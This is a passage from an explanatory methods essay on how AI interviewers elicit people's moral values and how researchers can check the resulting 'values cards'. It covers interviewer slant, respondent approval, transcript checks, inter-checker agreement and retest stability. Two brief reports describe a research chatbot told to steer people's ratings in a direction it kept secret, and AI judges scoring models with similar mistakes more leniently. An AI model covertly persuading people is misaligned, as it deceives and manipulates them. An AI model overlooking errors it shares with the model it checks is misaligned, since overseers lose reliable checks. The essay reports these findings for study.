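In an Ohio State experiment in December 2024, Austin and colleagues randomly divided 2,243 Americans into five groups and asked them about letting undocumented immigrants stay legally if they meet certain requirements, and about raising tariffs. The first group only chose an answer on a seven-point scale. The second, a comparison for the interviews, chose an answer and then wrote why. The third chose an answer and then talked to an AI interviewer, the fourth was interviewed before choosing an answer, and the fifth had only the interview. The researchers told the interviewer to ask at most three follow-up questions and not to lead participants.

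People who were interviewed before answering supported legal status for immigrants by 0.35 points more than the others did (95 per cent interval 0.13 to 0.57). Their views on tariffs didn't shift. Their question also included a sentence that nobody else saw, asking for a summary now that they had "thought it through", which may have caused some of the difference.

Four of the groups answered the seven-point questions again later in the same survey. The table shows how two of these groups differed from people who had only chosen an answer.

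| Difference from the group that only chose an answer | Wrote a reason | Talked to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Extra share who changed their answer on immigration | 6 percentage points | 13 percentage points |
| Extra share who changed their answer on tariffs | 3 percentage points | 8 percentage points |
| Average move towards the extremes, immigration | 0.057 points | 0.064 points |
| Average move towards the extremes, tariffs | 0.024 points | 0.045 points |

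The paper's abstract emphasises that people became more polarised after explaining themselves to the AI. But the shifts were tiny, and on immigration, people who wrote a reason shifted almost as much, though the estimates for writing are too uncertain to rule out no effect. The AI interviewer's own effect is clearer in the number of people who changed their answer at all. Even that comparison isn't quite fair, because the writers answered one short question and took about nine minutes to finish the whole survey, compared with about twelve for the people who talked to the AI afterwards.

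The interview also affected which reasons people gave. Those who favoured tariffs were more likely to mention domestic production if they had chosen an answer before the interview, and more likely to mention protecting jobs if the interview came first. Values cards record reasons, so this order could change a card even when the person's verdict stays the same. The interviewer rarely caused bias in any obvious way. An automated check found that it pushed back against respondents in about 5 per cent of interviews, which the researchers thought was probably an overestimate.

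These results show that a fairly neutral interviewer can change people's answers more than a text box does. But they come from a preliminary draft and cover only two policy opinions in a single session, so they are limited evidence about how interviews affect a person's values.

For a closer comparison with writing, Li, Qian and colleagues gave 1,173 Americans seven minutes with a neutral Socratic chatbot, written questions covering the same material, or an unrelated video. Participants then discussed a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, in groups of three. Those who had talked to the chatbot tended to change their opinions after that reflection, while the others changed theirs after the group discussion. A neutral interviewer may therefore cause some changes that a conversation with other people would have caused later. The chatbot also asked people to consider how an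 opponent might reason, which a plain values interview might not do.

### Interviewers of opposite slant

A writing group shows whether an interviewer has an effect. Researchers can find out how much the interviewer's slant matters by randomly assigning people to interviewers that lean in opposite directions. The clearest example is *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, in which Pengzhao Lyu and colleagues prompted one copy of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules and another to reason from consequences. They first asked 124 people to judge 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, the participants discussed each dilemma with one of the two models before judging it, and two weeks after that they judged them all alone again.

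The researchers used a method that separately estimates how much a person leans towards rules and towards consequences. Each model strengthened the leaning it argued for and left the other unchanged. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on rules and 0.98 on consequences. Two weeks later, they differed by 0.53 and 0.73. The study had no group without a model, so it measures the difference between the effects of two slanted models, not how far a neutral interviewer would move anyone.

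*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared a balanced chatbot with ones that opposed or agreed with the participant. Among the 83 participants, 59 per cent of those whose chatbot opposed them changed their opinion, compared with 31 per cent of those with a balanced chatbot and 33 per cent of those whose chatbot agreed with them. The study had no group that talked to nobody, so it's impossible to know how many would have changed their minds anyway, even with the balanced chatbot.

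The slant in a values interview could be much subtler. Two versions of a prompt might differ only in what the interviewer follows up. When a respondent mentions both a promise and someone's suffering, one version asks about the promise and the other about the suffering, and neither argues for a position. If the two groups end with average ratings of 4.1 and 4.9 on the seven-point scale, the choice of follow-up alone can shift ratings by 0.8 points.

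Researchers can use that figure to judge how much a small, accidental slant would matter. Suppose coders find that the interviewer in the main study asked about suffering in 60 per cent of such cases rather than 50. If the effect is proportional, the slant would have moved the average by about 0.08, which would be acceptable in most studies. An interviewer that asked about suffering every time would have moved it by 0.4. Since changes like these might last for weeks, researchers running the test should tell respondents afterwards which version they had and why.

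### Who the respondent thinks is listening

People may also report different values without having changed them, because they want to make a good impression. Researchers call this social desirability bias, and it depends on who is asking. In the British job survey, people sounded happier face to face than online. The Irish Times reports that dissatisfaction in the face-to-face interviews was 17 per cent in 2012 and had fallen by 2024. If a researcher had moved the survey online in 2024, they would have found a rise instead and concluded that British workers had become much unhappier.

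People may treat a machine more like a form than like a person. *MimiTalk* (2025) cites 2020 research in which people answered sensitive questions more candidly through anonymous digital interfaces than with human interviewers. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable discussing subjects such as personal finances and violence with an AI as with a human, but many of them were only equally comfortable. Six people in the second survey preferred the AI, and none did in the first. Respondents who feel comfortable may also still answer dishonestly.

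AI interviewing can leave other distortions in place or introduce new ones. When Barari and colleagues had chatbots sort people's answers into categories during the survey, respondents' tendency to agree slightly increased the number of wrong matches. Causal Map (2026), a company's notes on AI interviewing, cites a 2025 hiring study in which answers showed less social desirability bias but were also worse at predicting what they were meant to predict. According to the notes, some people also say what they think the algorithm rewards. In a values interview, respondents who know that their answers may shape a widely used chatbot have a further reason to sound more certain than they are.

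A human may still be listening when an AI conducts the interview. Because of this concern, Teng and colleagues ran their Chinese-language conversations with an experimenter who couldn't understand Chinese, and told participants so. An online respondent has no such assurance and may reasonably wonder whether an employee of the AI company will read her account of a pregnancy scare.

To measure these effects, researchers could randomly assign people to answer the same question with a human interviewer, with an AI or on a form. A separate panel could judge beforehand which answers would make someone look good. If only the human group leaned towards those answers, and the AI group's ratings resembled the form group's, that would suggest the AI doesn't push people towards flattering answers any more than a form does. The comparison still wouldn't prove that the form recorded people's true values,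 because there is no official record of anyone's values to check it against.

### Found, made or learned

Whether a change in values counts as an error depends on what values are. On one view, they exist before anyone asks about them. The woman in the abortion interview already cared how others would feel before GPT-4 sent its first message. A good interview records that concern as it was, and any shift the interviewer causes is an error. Rahman and colleagues lean toward this view when they compare their result to a compass needle deflected by a nearby magnet. Their evidence fits the comparison, since the shift had reversed by the next task, and they cite research in which people's broader priorities changed only slowly over years.

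On another view, people partly form their values as they answer. If an opinion summarizes whatever came to mind, then a quick answer and an answer after an interview summarize different sets of thoughts, and Austin and colleagues say that researchers have no clear way to decide which is the "true" attitude. Charles Taylor, whose definition of values underlies the values card, similarly held that putting what one cares about into words can change it. It is therefore odd to treat the card as simply recording values the person already had.

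One objection to the second view is that people can't make just any values. The woman in the abortion interview, for example, kept objecting to her card even under pressure. But the second view allows for limits on what people can make, just as clay limits what a potter can make. An experiment with interviewers of opposite slant roughly measures how much the cards a person would accept can differ, which is what matters in practice.

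A third view is that some changes are moral learning. Suppose someone begins by wanting to lecture the girl, then realises halfway through the interview that she'd forgotten how frightened the girl must be. She has noticed something real, and it would be perverse to record her first answer because the interview hadn't yet "contaminated" it. This kind of learning is the ideal behind Socratic midwifery and the moral graph's judgments of which values are wiser. But any persuader would like to describe the changes they cause as learning. Teng and colleagues' prompt told the chatbot to make people's ratings "more justified and more reflective" while pushing them in a direction it had to keep secret.

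### Evidence that would tell learning from persuasion

Learning and persuasion can both produce changes that last and spread to new questions, so neither property is enough to tell them apart. A passing effect, such as the one Rahman and colleagues found, looks more like a shift of attention than learning or persuasion. Lyu and colleagues report that their models' influence carried over to opinions about public policy, as one would expect from either a lesson or successful propaganda.

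A better test is to assign people who start with the same views to interviewers with opposite slants. Their views should end up similar if they are responding to good reasons, and move apart if they are simply following the interviewer. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, the two groups moved apart and were still apart two weeks later.

However, the test can mislead in both directions. The groups might move apart because each has learned only part of what matters. A respondent who has thought hard about promises and one who has thought hard about suffering may both understand more than they did before. To check for this, the researcher can then send each group to the other interviewer. If both groups start at 4.0, one might go to 4.8 and then 4.4, while the other goes to 3.6 and then 4.4. They would then have reached the same view, as we would expect if they were learning.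 If the groups instead swapped scores, with the first ending at 3.6 and the second at 4.8, each would be agreeing with whichever interviewer it had met last.

Agreement can also come from a bias the interviewers share. Rahman and colleagues' participants moved in the same direction with three companies' models. The researchers suspect that the models have similar cultural leanings, though the participants might all have noticed something about the dilemmas. The persuasive chatbot in Hong Kong brought people closer together only because its designers had told it to push everyone towards the middle. The groups assigned to interviewers with opposite slants therefore need to be comparable at the start, and it would help if humans from different moral traditions conducted some of the interviews.

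Researchers can ask respondents to judge the change themselves by showing them their earlier and later answers, explaining which way the interviewer leaned, and asking which answer they stand by and why. Others can then assess a reason such as "I'd forgotten she might be scared of her parents." If a respondent can't say what changed, there is less reason to trust the later answer. But respondents' judgments aren't enough on their own, because knowing about an influence doesn't always undo it. Teng and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even when the researchers had warned them.

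None of these experiments ran the full test on a values interview. A researcher who wants to keep the question open should store the respondent's answers from before and after the interview, along with the message that came just before any change of mind. A developer who thinks people already hold their values before the interview could then train on the earlier answer. One who thinks people can learn morally during the interview could train on the later answer, provided that respondents whose interviewer leaned the other way also reached it.

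## Checking the written summary

Developers train on a model's written summary, whether they trust the respondent's answer from before or after the interview. The summary can be wrong even when the interview went well. For example, GPT-4's card for the woman in the abortion interview added feelings she had never mentioned and left out one of her concerns. Researchers can catch such errors by asking the respondent whether the card matches what she meant, or by comparing it with the transcript of what she said.

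### Asking the respondent

Qualitative researchers have long used member checking, in which they show each participant a summary, send back the whole transcript, or return to discuss the findings of the entire study. Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba gave the practice much of its standing in *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985), where they called it "the most crucial technique for establishing credibility". COREQ, a widely used checklist for reporting interview studies, still includes an item on whether participants gave feedback on the findings.

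Other methodologists doubt the value of member checks. Janice Morse (2015), in *Critical Analysis of Strategies for Determining Rigor in Qualitative Inquiry*, objected that an analysis combines many people's accounts, so no single participant can confirm it. David Thomas (2017), in *Feedback from Research Participants*, found little evidence that member checks had made studies more credible. Morse's objection hardly applies to a values card, which describes one person, but Thomas's finding does, because a check's common use among researchers doesn't show that it works.

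A chatbot can summarise an interview within seconds, so the respondent can check the summary while she still remembers what she said. A human researcher might not return with one for weeks. Cuevas and colleagues built this check into their chatbot, and knew of no earlier study that had done it in real time or at scale with open-ended answers. Only 122 of their 399 participants saw a summary, written by GPT-3.5-turbo. All but seven of the 122 (94 per cent) agreed with theirs, as judged by one researcher who read the replies. With so few people disagreeing, the true rate of disagreement among similar participants could be anywhere from about 3 to 11 per cent.

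The model's task in that study was fairly easy. The participants worked for a large technology company and were discussing which qualities AI systems should have, such as fairness. Each summary covered opinions the person had stated in roughly the previous 15 minutes, so the model could mostly repeat them, whereas a values card has to describe the values behind an opinion. Participants had also rated the same qualities on a form before the chat. The researchers could have checked the summaries against those ratings without relying on anyone's approval, but they left that comparison for later work.

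In the best-known result for values cards, Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1 per cent of the participants in their trial felt well represented, counting a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 as agreement. This figure covers the whole process, including voting on other people's values, so it does not measure how many cards were accurate. One survey question was "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" Someone with a poor card might say yes because she liked the cards she had voted for.

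The trial's design also favoured approval, since participants could edit a card until they were satisfied before moving on. Even so, a participant could finish with a card she had only partly accepted, as the conditional yes in the abortion interview shows. The researchers found no correlation between how ideological people's first replies were and how well the values expressed what they cared about. They take this as a sign that the interview works for ideological people too, but the same result would appear if nearly everyone approved whatever card they got.

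### Values inferred from a month of chat

For *AI and My Values*, published in January 2026, researchers recruited 20 people, with an average age of 23, through personal and professional networks. Each participant chatted for about a month with a companion called Day, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Day's instructions told it to behave like a good friend and did not mention values. Participants then judged a model's interpretation of their conversations, which was more ambitious than a summary of an interview, using a set of exhibits called the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit (VAPT).

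Participants first saw a graph that linked topics from the chats to areas of life such as work and leisure. Eighteen of the 20 agreed that it represented their values accurately.

In a later, harder test, a model used only the participants' chats to predict their answers to a standard 57-item values questionnaire, which they had already filled in. On the six-point scale, it gave the person's own answer 30.1 per cent of the time and came within one point 63.6 per cent of the time. Two people answering at random would match 17 per cent of the time and come within one point 44 per cent of the time. The model clearly did better, but real answers cluster, so a model that knew nothing about the individual could also beat the random figures.

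The researchers then drew two charts of each person's values, one from the person's own answers and one from the model's. They asked each person which chart better represented their values, without saying which was which. Fifteen people chose the chart based on their own answers and five chose the model's. If everyone had picked at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 per cent of the time.

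These results don't contradict each other, because the graph and the chart are different things, but they show how much people's answers depend on the question. Nearly everyone approved a model's portrait when they saw it alone, but most preferred another portrait when they could compare the two. Preferring the model's chart wasn't always a mistake. One of the five said she had misread some of the survey questions, and another suspected that, as a Korean, she tended to choose the middle of a scale.

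### Why people say yes

Some people approve a summary out of acquiescence. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser describe a clear example in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). When some Americans were asked whether individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, about 60 per cent agreed. Others were asked whether social conditions are more to blame, and about 57 per cent agreed. At least a sixth of people would therefore have agreed with either statement. Approving a summary is also attractive because it usually ends the interview.

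A card can also be true of the respondent but equally true of many other people. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer describes giving 39 students a personality questionnaire. A week later, he gave each student a sketch that he presented as their own result. The sketches were identical, and Forer had taken most of the statements from an astrology book. One statement was that the reader had a great need for other people to like and admire them. On average, the students rated the sketch's accuracy at 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 5.

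A values card could get a high rating in the same way. Suppose a card listed "moments when the person feels truly heard" as something for ChatGPT to attend to. Few respondents would object, whatever they had said in the interview. Such a card might get more approval than a specific one, because a specific card gives people more to disagree with. A developer who chose between two interviewers by their cards' approval rates could end up with the one that wrote vaguer cards.

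People sometimes approve a summary that reverses what they said. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg demonstrated this in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They gave 160 people a form on a clipboard and asked how far they agreed with 12 statements about moral principles or current issues, such as government surveillance of e-mail. When participants turned the page, a slip carrying two of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, revealing statements on the form with the opposite meaning. The participants' original ratings for those two now expressed the opposite of their views.

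The researchers then asked people to explain their answers. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one of the two reversals, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Psychologists call this failure to notice *choice blindness*. Someone who has spent 15 minutes explaining a value has probably thought harder about it than someone rating survey statements, and so might notice a reversal more often. But a card rarely reverses a value outright, and the more common errors, shifting the emphasis or dropping a condition, are harder to spot.

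Showing people a model's explanation can make their check of its answers less reliable. In *AI and My Values*, one participant had answered 5 out of 6 when the questionnaire asked whether it mattered to him that his country was secure and stable. The model gave him a 2 and explained that he didn't really think about the subject, but it had just never come up in the chats. When he read the explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, but he may also have given up a value because he hadn't mentioned it to a chatbot. *AI and My Values* treats the case as automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine.

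### Getting more from the respondent's answer

Respondents know best what they meant, which is a good reason to take it seriously when one rejects a summary during member checking. Acquiescence, tiredness and a fluent explanation all push people towards approving the summary, so someone who rejects it has usually noticed a problem. Researchers should report what the dissenters objected to as well as how many there were.

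Researchers can also make it easy for respondents to criticize the card. The interviewer could ask "Which line is least like you?" or "What would you change first?" instead of asking whether the card is right. It should wait until the respondent has answered before explaining how the model arrived at the card.

To find out how carefully people read their cards, researchers could plant errors. Suppose that they change one line in the cards of 100 randomly chosen respondents, and 40 of them object to the change. Among the respondents whose cards they left alone, 12 per cent object to something. If people notice real errors as often as planted ones, then:

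share of cards with a real error = 0.12 ÷ 0.40 = 0.30

An approval rate of 88 per cent would then mean that 30 per cent of the cards contain errors. The estimate depends on how obvious the planted errors are, so they should resemble the mistakes the model actually makes, such as leaving out "only with fellow Christians".

Planting errors risks changing respondents' views. In a later experiment, Strandberg and colleagues found that people who accepted a false version of their political answers moved towards it, and that the change could last at least a week (*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, 2018). Researchers should therefore plant errors in only a small share of cards and correct them before the respondent leaves. A respondent who approves a card that the model got wrong by accident, and perhaps explains why it is right, may also come to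 hold the value it describes.

### Choosing one's own card from four

A stronger check is to show each person four cards written by a model, one from her own interview and three from other people's, and ask which one best describes what she cares about.

Suppose that 100 people take this test. Earlier, 90 of them had called their card accurate, but only 60 now pick it out. A person who guessed would be right 25 per cent of the time, so the 60 include some lucky guesses. If everyone either recognises their card or picks one of the four at random, the share who really recognise it is:

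recognition = (share who pick their own card − share expected by chance) ÷ (1 − share expected by chance)

(0.60 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.47

About 47 people recognised their card and 53 did not. Even if all 47 had called their card accurate, 43 of the other 53 must have done so too, so at least four in five of the people who couldn't tell their card from someone else's had approved it. With only 100 people, the recognition rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.59.

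The result depends heavily on the other three cards. If they were all secular, the woman in the abortion interview would probably pick "Religious Adherence" for its title, and her choice would be weak evidence that its contents match her values. A better alternative would be "Faith-Anchored Personal Growth", which participants in Klingefjord and colleagues' study judged the wisest card in the same branch of the moral graph. It directs ChatGPT to consider a person's own relationship with her faith and the importance of her conscience. If she preferred that card, it would be worth asking her why.

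One of the four could also be a vague card written to suit almost anyone. If people chose it as often as their own, the interviewer's cards would be as generic as Forer's sketches. Another could be the respondent's own card with one line changed, to test whether the details matter to her. Researchers should analyse choices involving the altered card separately, since someone who picks it has still recognised most of her own.

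Respondents must take the test before they see or edit their card, or they could pass it from memory. They could also recognize their card by its wording. Someone who mentioned a commandment in the interview might look for the word "commandment" without reading further, so a model should first rewrite all four cards in the same style and remove details from people's lives. Respondents should also be able to say that two cards fit equally well, because many people share values, and a respondent's card may be accurate even if they can't choose between it and a similar one.

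A high score would show that a card distinguishes one respondent from others, but not that every line on it is right. Like the respondent's approval, it also couldn't show whether she already held the value or got it from the interviewer.

No published study of values cards appears to have run this test. The closest is an experiment in *AI and My Values*, in which each participant read four unlabelled answers to the same question and rated from 1 to 6 how much each one sounded like them. A model wrote all four, basing one on the participant's chats, one on their questionnaire, one on random values and one on values opposite to theirs. Everyone got the same two questions, and each participant wrote three more, such as "What does love mean to you?"

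| Basis for the model's answer | Wealth and responsibility | Community or individual freedom | Participants' own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The person's questionnaire | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Opposite values | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

People could clearly tell answers based on their own information from the rest. But answers based on random values scored around the middle of the scale, partly because some were general enough to suit anyone, as in Forer's experiment. If the researchers had collected ratings only for the answers based on chats, readers would not know to compare the average of 4.8 with about 3.5 rather than 1.

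The ratings also mix an answer's content with its style. A model that had read someone's chats could copy their tone, and participants commented on style more than on anything else. Values cards have less of this problem because a model writes them all in a similar voice. Participants also rated each answer separately, so they never had to choose between them. One man gave a 6 to both the answer based on his chats and the one based on opposite values, because he agreed with different parts of each.

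### Checking the card against the transcript

The respondent's approval can't show that a card came from what she said, so the card has to be checked against the transcript. The check begins by splitting the card into single claims about her. A person or a model then pairs each claim with the quotation that best supports it. Because models sometimes invent quotations or take them from the interviewer, software checks that each quotation appears word for word in the respondent's messages. Finally, a checker reads the quotation with the messages around it and marks the claim as supported or unsupported.

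The table applies this to the abortion interview. The first claim comes from the card and the next two come from GPT-4's messages to the woman. The card should have contained the last one.

| Claim about the participant | Nearest evidence in the transcript | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She attends to feelings of loyalty and blessing. | None | Unsupported |
| She reflects on the full outcomes of her actions. | She "did not fully consider the full outcome" when she thought she was pregnant. | Unsupported, and the past example contradicts it |
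| Consulting the Bible makes her more confident. | She said yes after GPT-4 suggested it. | Agreed to but not volunteered |
| She thinks of how others would feel. | She said this in answer to an open question. | Supported |

The third claim is harder to judge because she did agree with it. A study therefore needs a written rule, before checking starts, for claims that rest on agreement with the interviewer. The safest rule is to count them as unsupported and ask the respondent about them again in neutral words.

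A genuine quotation can mislead when read out of context. The woman said she had been "more concerned about myself", and a careless checker could accept those words as evidence that she values independence. The surrounding messages show that she was describing a choice she no longer approves of.

Checking every claim on a card will still miss whatever the card leaves out. To catch omissions, the checker has to work in the other direction as well, listing everything the respondent said she attends to and looking for each item on the card. A study can then report two figures:

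support = claims with a supporting quotation ÷ all claims on the card

coverage = things the respondent said she attends to that are on the card ÷ all such things in the transcript

If a card makes five claims and the transcript supports four, its support is 80 per cent. If the respondent named six things and the card includes four of them, its coverage is 67 per cent. Both figures are needed, because a card with one cautious line could have perfect support and very low coverage. The list of things the respondent named should include conditions, such as the woman's restriction to fellow Christians, because dropping a condition can change a value more than dropping a whole line.

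### How model summaries go wrong

One common fault to check for is a claim broader than the one in the source. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain broad generalisations. Asking for accuracy did not solve the problem, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

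The study used models that are no longer the latest, and it looked at scientific papers rather than values interviews, but the changes it describes are easy to recognise on a card. A model may turn the finding that a drug helped the patients in a trial into a general statement that the drug helps. In an interview, "I asked my pastor that time" could become "She seeks guidance from religious leaders". The change of tense turns one decision into a habit, and a developer might train a model on that habit. Checkers should look closely at any present-tense line that rests on a single story.

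Models also tend to leave out what only a few people say. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), Zhu, Yang and colleagues collected opinions from 3,000 people on ten public questions, had 18 models summarise them, and used the judgments of another 4,500 people to build a scoring method for the summaries. The models consistently underrepresented minority positions.

A summary of one interview may leave out a remark that the respondent makes only once, much as a summary of many people's views may leave out a minority. The woman in the abortion interview mentioned her faith repeatedly and said only once that she thinks of how others would feel. The card was about her faith and left out the other remark. Frequency is a poor guide to importance here, partly because the interviewer influences it. GPT-4 kept returning to her faith, so she kept talking about it.

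*AI and My Values* reports further faults specific to values. The model treated silence as indifference, as it did with the man who had never discussed his country's security. It also read too much into small details. One participant rated being wealthy 5 out of 6, but the model gave him a 2, citing a cheap kebab he had eaten for lunch. He agreed he had eaten it but thought the argument was "super forced". Checking that a quotation exists would not catch this error, because the model drew a bad inference from a real quotation.

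More worryingly, the model tended to overestimate how much people valued making up their own minds and underestimate how much they valued tradition. The researchers suspect it learned this from its training data. Twenty young people are too few to show how general the tendency is, and an interviewer that asks about values directly may be less prone to it. But a collection of cards with this bias would make the public seem less traditional than it is. Researchers could test for the bias by calculating support and coverage separately for religious and secular respondents.

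### Agreement between two checkers

Whether a quotation supports a claim is a matter of judgment, so a study needs at least two checkers who work independently. One should be a person and the other can be a model, preferably not the one that wrote the cards. Suppose that they check 100 claims, with these results:

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Human: supported | 80 | 6 |
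| Human: unsupported | 6 | 8 |

The model and the human agree on 88 of 100 claims. That is only slightly more than the 86 they would have agreed on if the model had marked every claim as supported without reading it.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

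Each checker marked 86 per cent of the claims as supported and 14 per cent as unsupported. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would say "supported" for 0.86 × 0.86 of the claims, or 74 per cent, and both would say "unsupported" for 0.14 × 0.14, or 2 per cent. Chance alone would therefore give 76 per cent agreement:

kappa = (0.88 − 0.76) ÷ (1 − 0.76) = 0.50

Kappa is 1 when the checkers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. The checker that marked everything as supported would get 0. Richard Landis and Gary Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, called values between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate", though they admitted their divisions were arbitrary.

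At least one checker rejected 20 of the claims, but both rejected only eight of them. The checkers were reliable at passing good claims but not at identifying bad ones, which is the purpose of the check. A third person should settle the 12 disputes, and the written rules may need to be clearer.

Kappa also depends on how common bad claims are. If the checkers had jointly passed 44 claims and jointly rejected 44, with the same 12 disputes, they would still have agreed on 88 per cent, but kappa would have been 0.76. A study should publish the whole table, because kappa alone could make checkers look worse when they work on better cards.

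### What both checkers miss

Two checkers can agree on a claim and both be wrong. The table allows a rough estimate of how many unsupported claims both of them passed. The human rejected 14 claims, and the model caught eight of these, or 57 per cent. If every rejection was correct and the model catches 57 per cent of all unsupported claims, its own 14 rejections imply a total of 24 or 25. The two checkers found 20 between them, so four or five unsupported claims probably remain among the 80 that both passed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations from how many marked fish they catch again.

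The estimate assumes that the checkers' mistakes are independent. If the human and the model tend to miss the same bad claims, more of them remain than estimated. The risk is greater when both checkers are models, especially models from the same family.

Models in a family usually learn from much of the same data, and their developer may adjust them using the same examples and ratings. For example, a model that has learned to associate Bible reading with loyalty might write "feelings of loyalty" on the card of someone who mentioned only the Bible. Another model in the family with the same association may pass that line, even if it is generally a capable checker.

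There is good evidence that models share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture made more similar errors. The larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

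Goel, Strüber and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A checker from another developer is therefore better than one from the same developer as the model that wrote the summary, but it is not a substitute for a person.

Human checking is practical at this scale. If 500 cards contain five claims each and a claim takes a minute to check, one person needs about 42 hours. A larger study could have the model check everything and have people read every claim it rejects, plus a random sample of those it passes. The sample matters most because it is the only way to discover errors the model misses. People can share blind spots too. A team of secular graduate students might all fail to notice that a card misdescribes a religious respondent, so the checkers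 should include people from the respondents' traditions.

### When the two checks disagree

A respondent will sometimes approve a line that the transcript doesn't support. The line may still be true, since the model can guess correctly about things the interview didn't cover. The interviewer could ask her an open question, such as "Can you tell me about a time when this mattered to you?" If she describes one, the study can quote her answer as support. If she can't, the line should come off the card, even though she approved it.

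Conversely, a respondent may reject a line on her card even though she clearly said it. She may have spoken loosely or changed her mind, or she may dislike how the words look in writing. The researcher should remove the line from the card, because the respondent doesn't endorse it, but should keep the original quotation and the reason she gives for rejecting it. If respondents often reject accurate quotations on one subject, they may be telling the interviewer things that they wouldn't want a chatbot to learn from.

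## Re-contacting respondents and testing predictions

A card can match the transcript line by line and still record only how someone felt on the day of the interview. Researchers have to contact the respondent again days or weeks later to learn whether a value lasts and whether it guides judgments the interview didn't cover.

### What a second contact can test

Researchers can run three tests at a second contact. They can repeat the original questions and count the matching answers, which measures test-retest reliability. They can show the respondent the record again and ask whether she still endorses it. They can also ask her to judge held-out cases, then compare her verdicts with predictions made from the record alone.

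Respondents should judge the held-out cases before they review the record. A respondent who has just reread a card about patience may judge the next case patiently in order to be consistent. Someone also needs to write down the predictions before she answers, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards.

A respondent can pass one test and fail another. One may endorse "Informed Autonomy" both times because few people would object to it, then judge many cases in ways nobody would predict from the card. Another may repeat every answer but reject the card, which suggests that the respondent's view is stable but the model described it badly. Approval after a delay is slightly better evidence than approval on the day because the respondent has had time to think without the interviewer, but acquiescence and vague wording can still produce it.

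A respondent who passes all three tests may still have got the value from the interviewer, because a chatbot's influence can last. The persuasive chatbot in Hong Kong shifted moral ratings, and those ratings had not shifted back after two weeks.

### How steady moral judgments are

People change their moral judgments even when no AI has interviewed them, so researchers should not expect respondents to repeat every answer. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated the same choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Both of their studies had small samples. In the second, stability was about 86 to 88 per cent for controversial choices and at least 99 per cent for uncontroversial ones.

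Boerstler and colleagues also cite work by Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in which people reversed 8 to 20 per cent of their judgments about sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether it is acceptable to harm one person to save others. Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* found that answers to these dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two general questionnaires about morality, on three different measures, even though the dilemmas are artificial enough that people might answer them carelessly.

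A larger kidney study shows more clearly which judgments change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, planned five sessions, each with 60 choices between imaginary patients, with up to three days between sessions. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the facts in a new order each time. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less so when the facts were evenly divided. They also tended to be less consistent when they considered more of the facts or took longer to answer, so carelessness doesn't explain all the changes.

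A departure from someone's usual answer is not the same as a mismatch between two contacts. Suppose a person gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question with probability *q*, independently each time. Two of her answers will differ if she departs from it on exactly one occasion:

chance of a mismatch = 2 × q × (1 − q)

If *q* is 0.80, the chance is 0.32. A study with two contacts could therefore find that nearly a third of answers changed even if nobody's leaning had changed.

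### How long to wait

Respondents who are asked again the next day may remember their answers and repeat them. After two years, some will have had children or left a church, so a changed answer may accurately reflect a change in their values. The gap was no more than about two weeks in both kidney studies, and Park and colleagues waited two weeks before repeating their surveys.

Two weeks may still be short enough for memory to make people's answers more consistent. Park and colleagues took most of their questions from the General Social Survey, which covers American life and opinion. For 131 of the questions, they compared their participants' consistency with an earlier estimate of each question's reliability, based on people who had answered it three times at two-year intervals. The correlation between participants' first and second answers, given two weeks apart, averaged 0.81, while the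 estimated reliability averaged 0.73. For questions about gender and family, the figures were 0.75 and 0.57. Real changes of opinion would have lowered the two-week correlation below the reliability. The researchers infer that few opinions changed in two weeks, and that people may have remembered some of their first answers or answered more consistently on an online form.

A third contact can separate unreliable answers from real change. Suppose that the measurement is equally reliable each time, and that people's views drift between contacts. The correlation between neighbouring contacts is then the reliability multiplied by the stability of the views over that interval. The correlation between the first and third contacts includes the drift from both intervals, but the reliability only once. It follows that:

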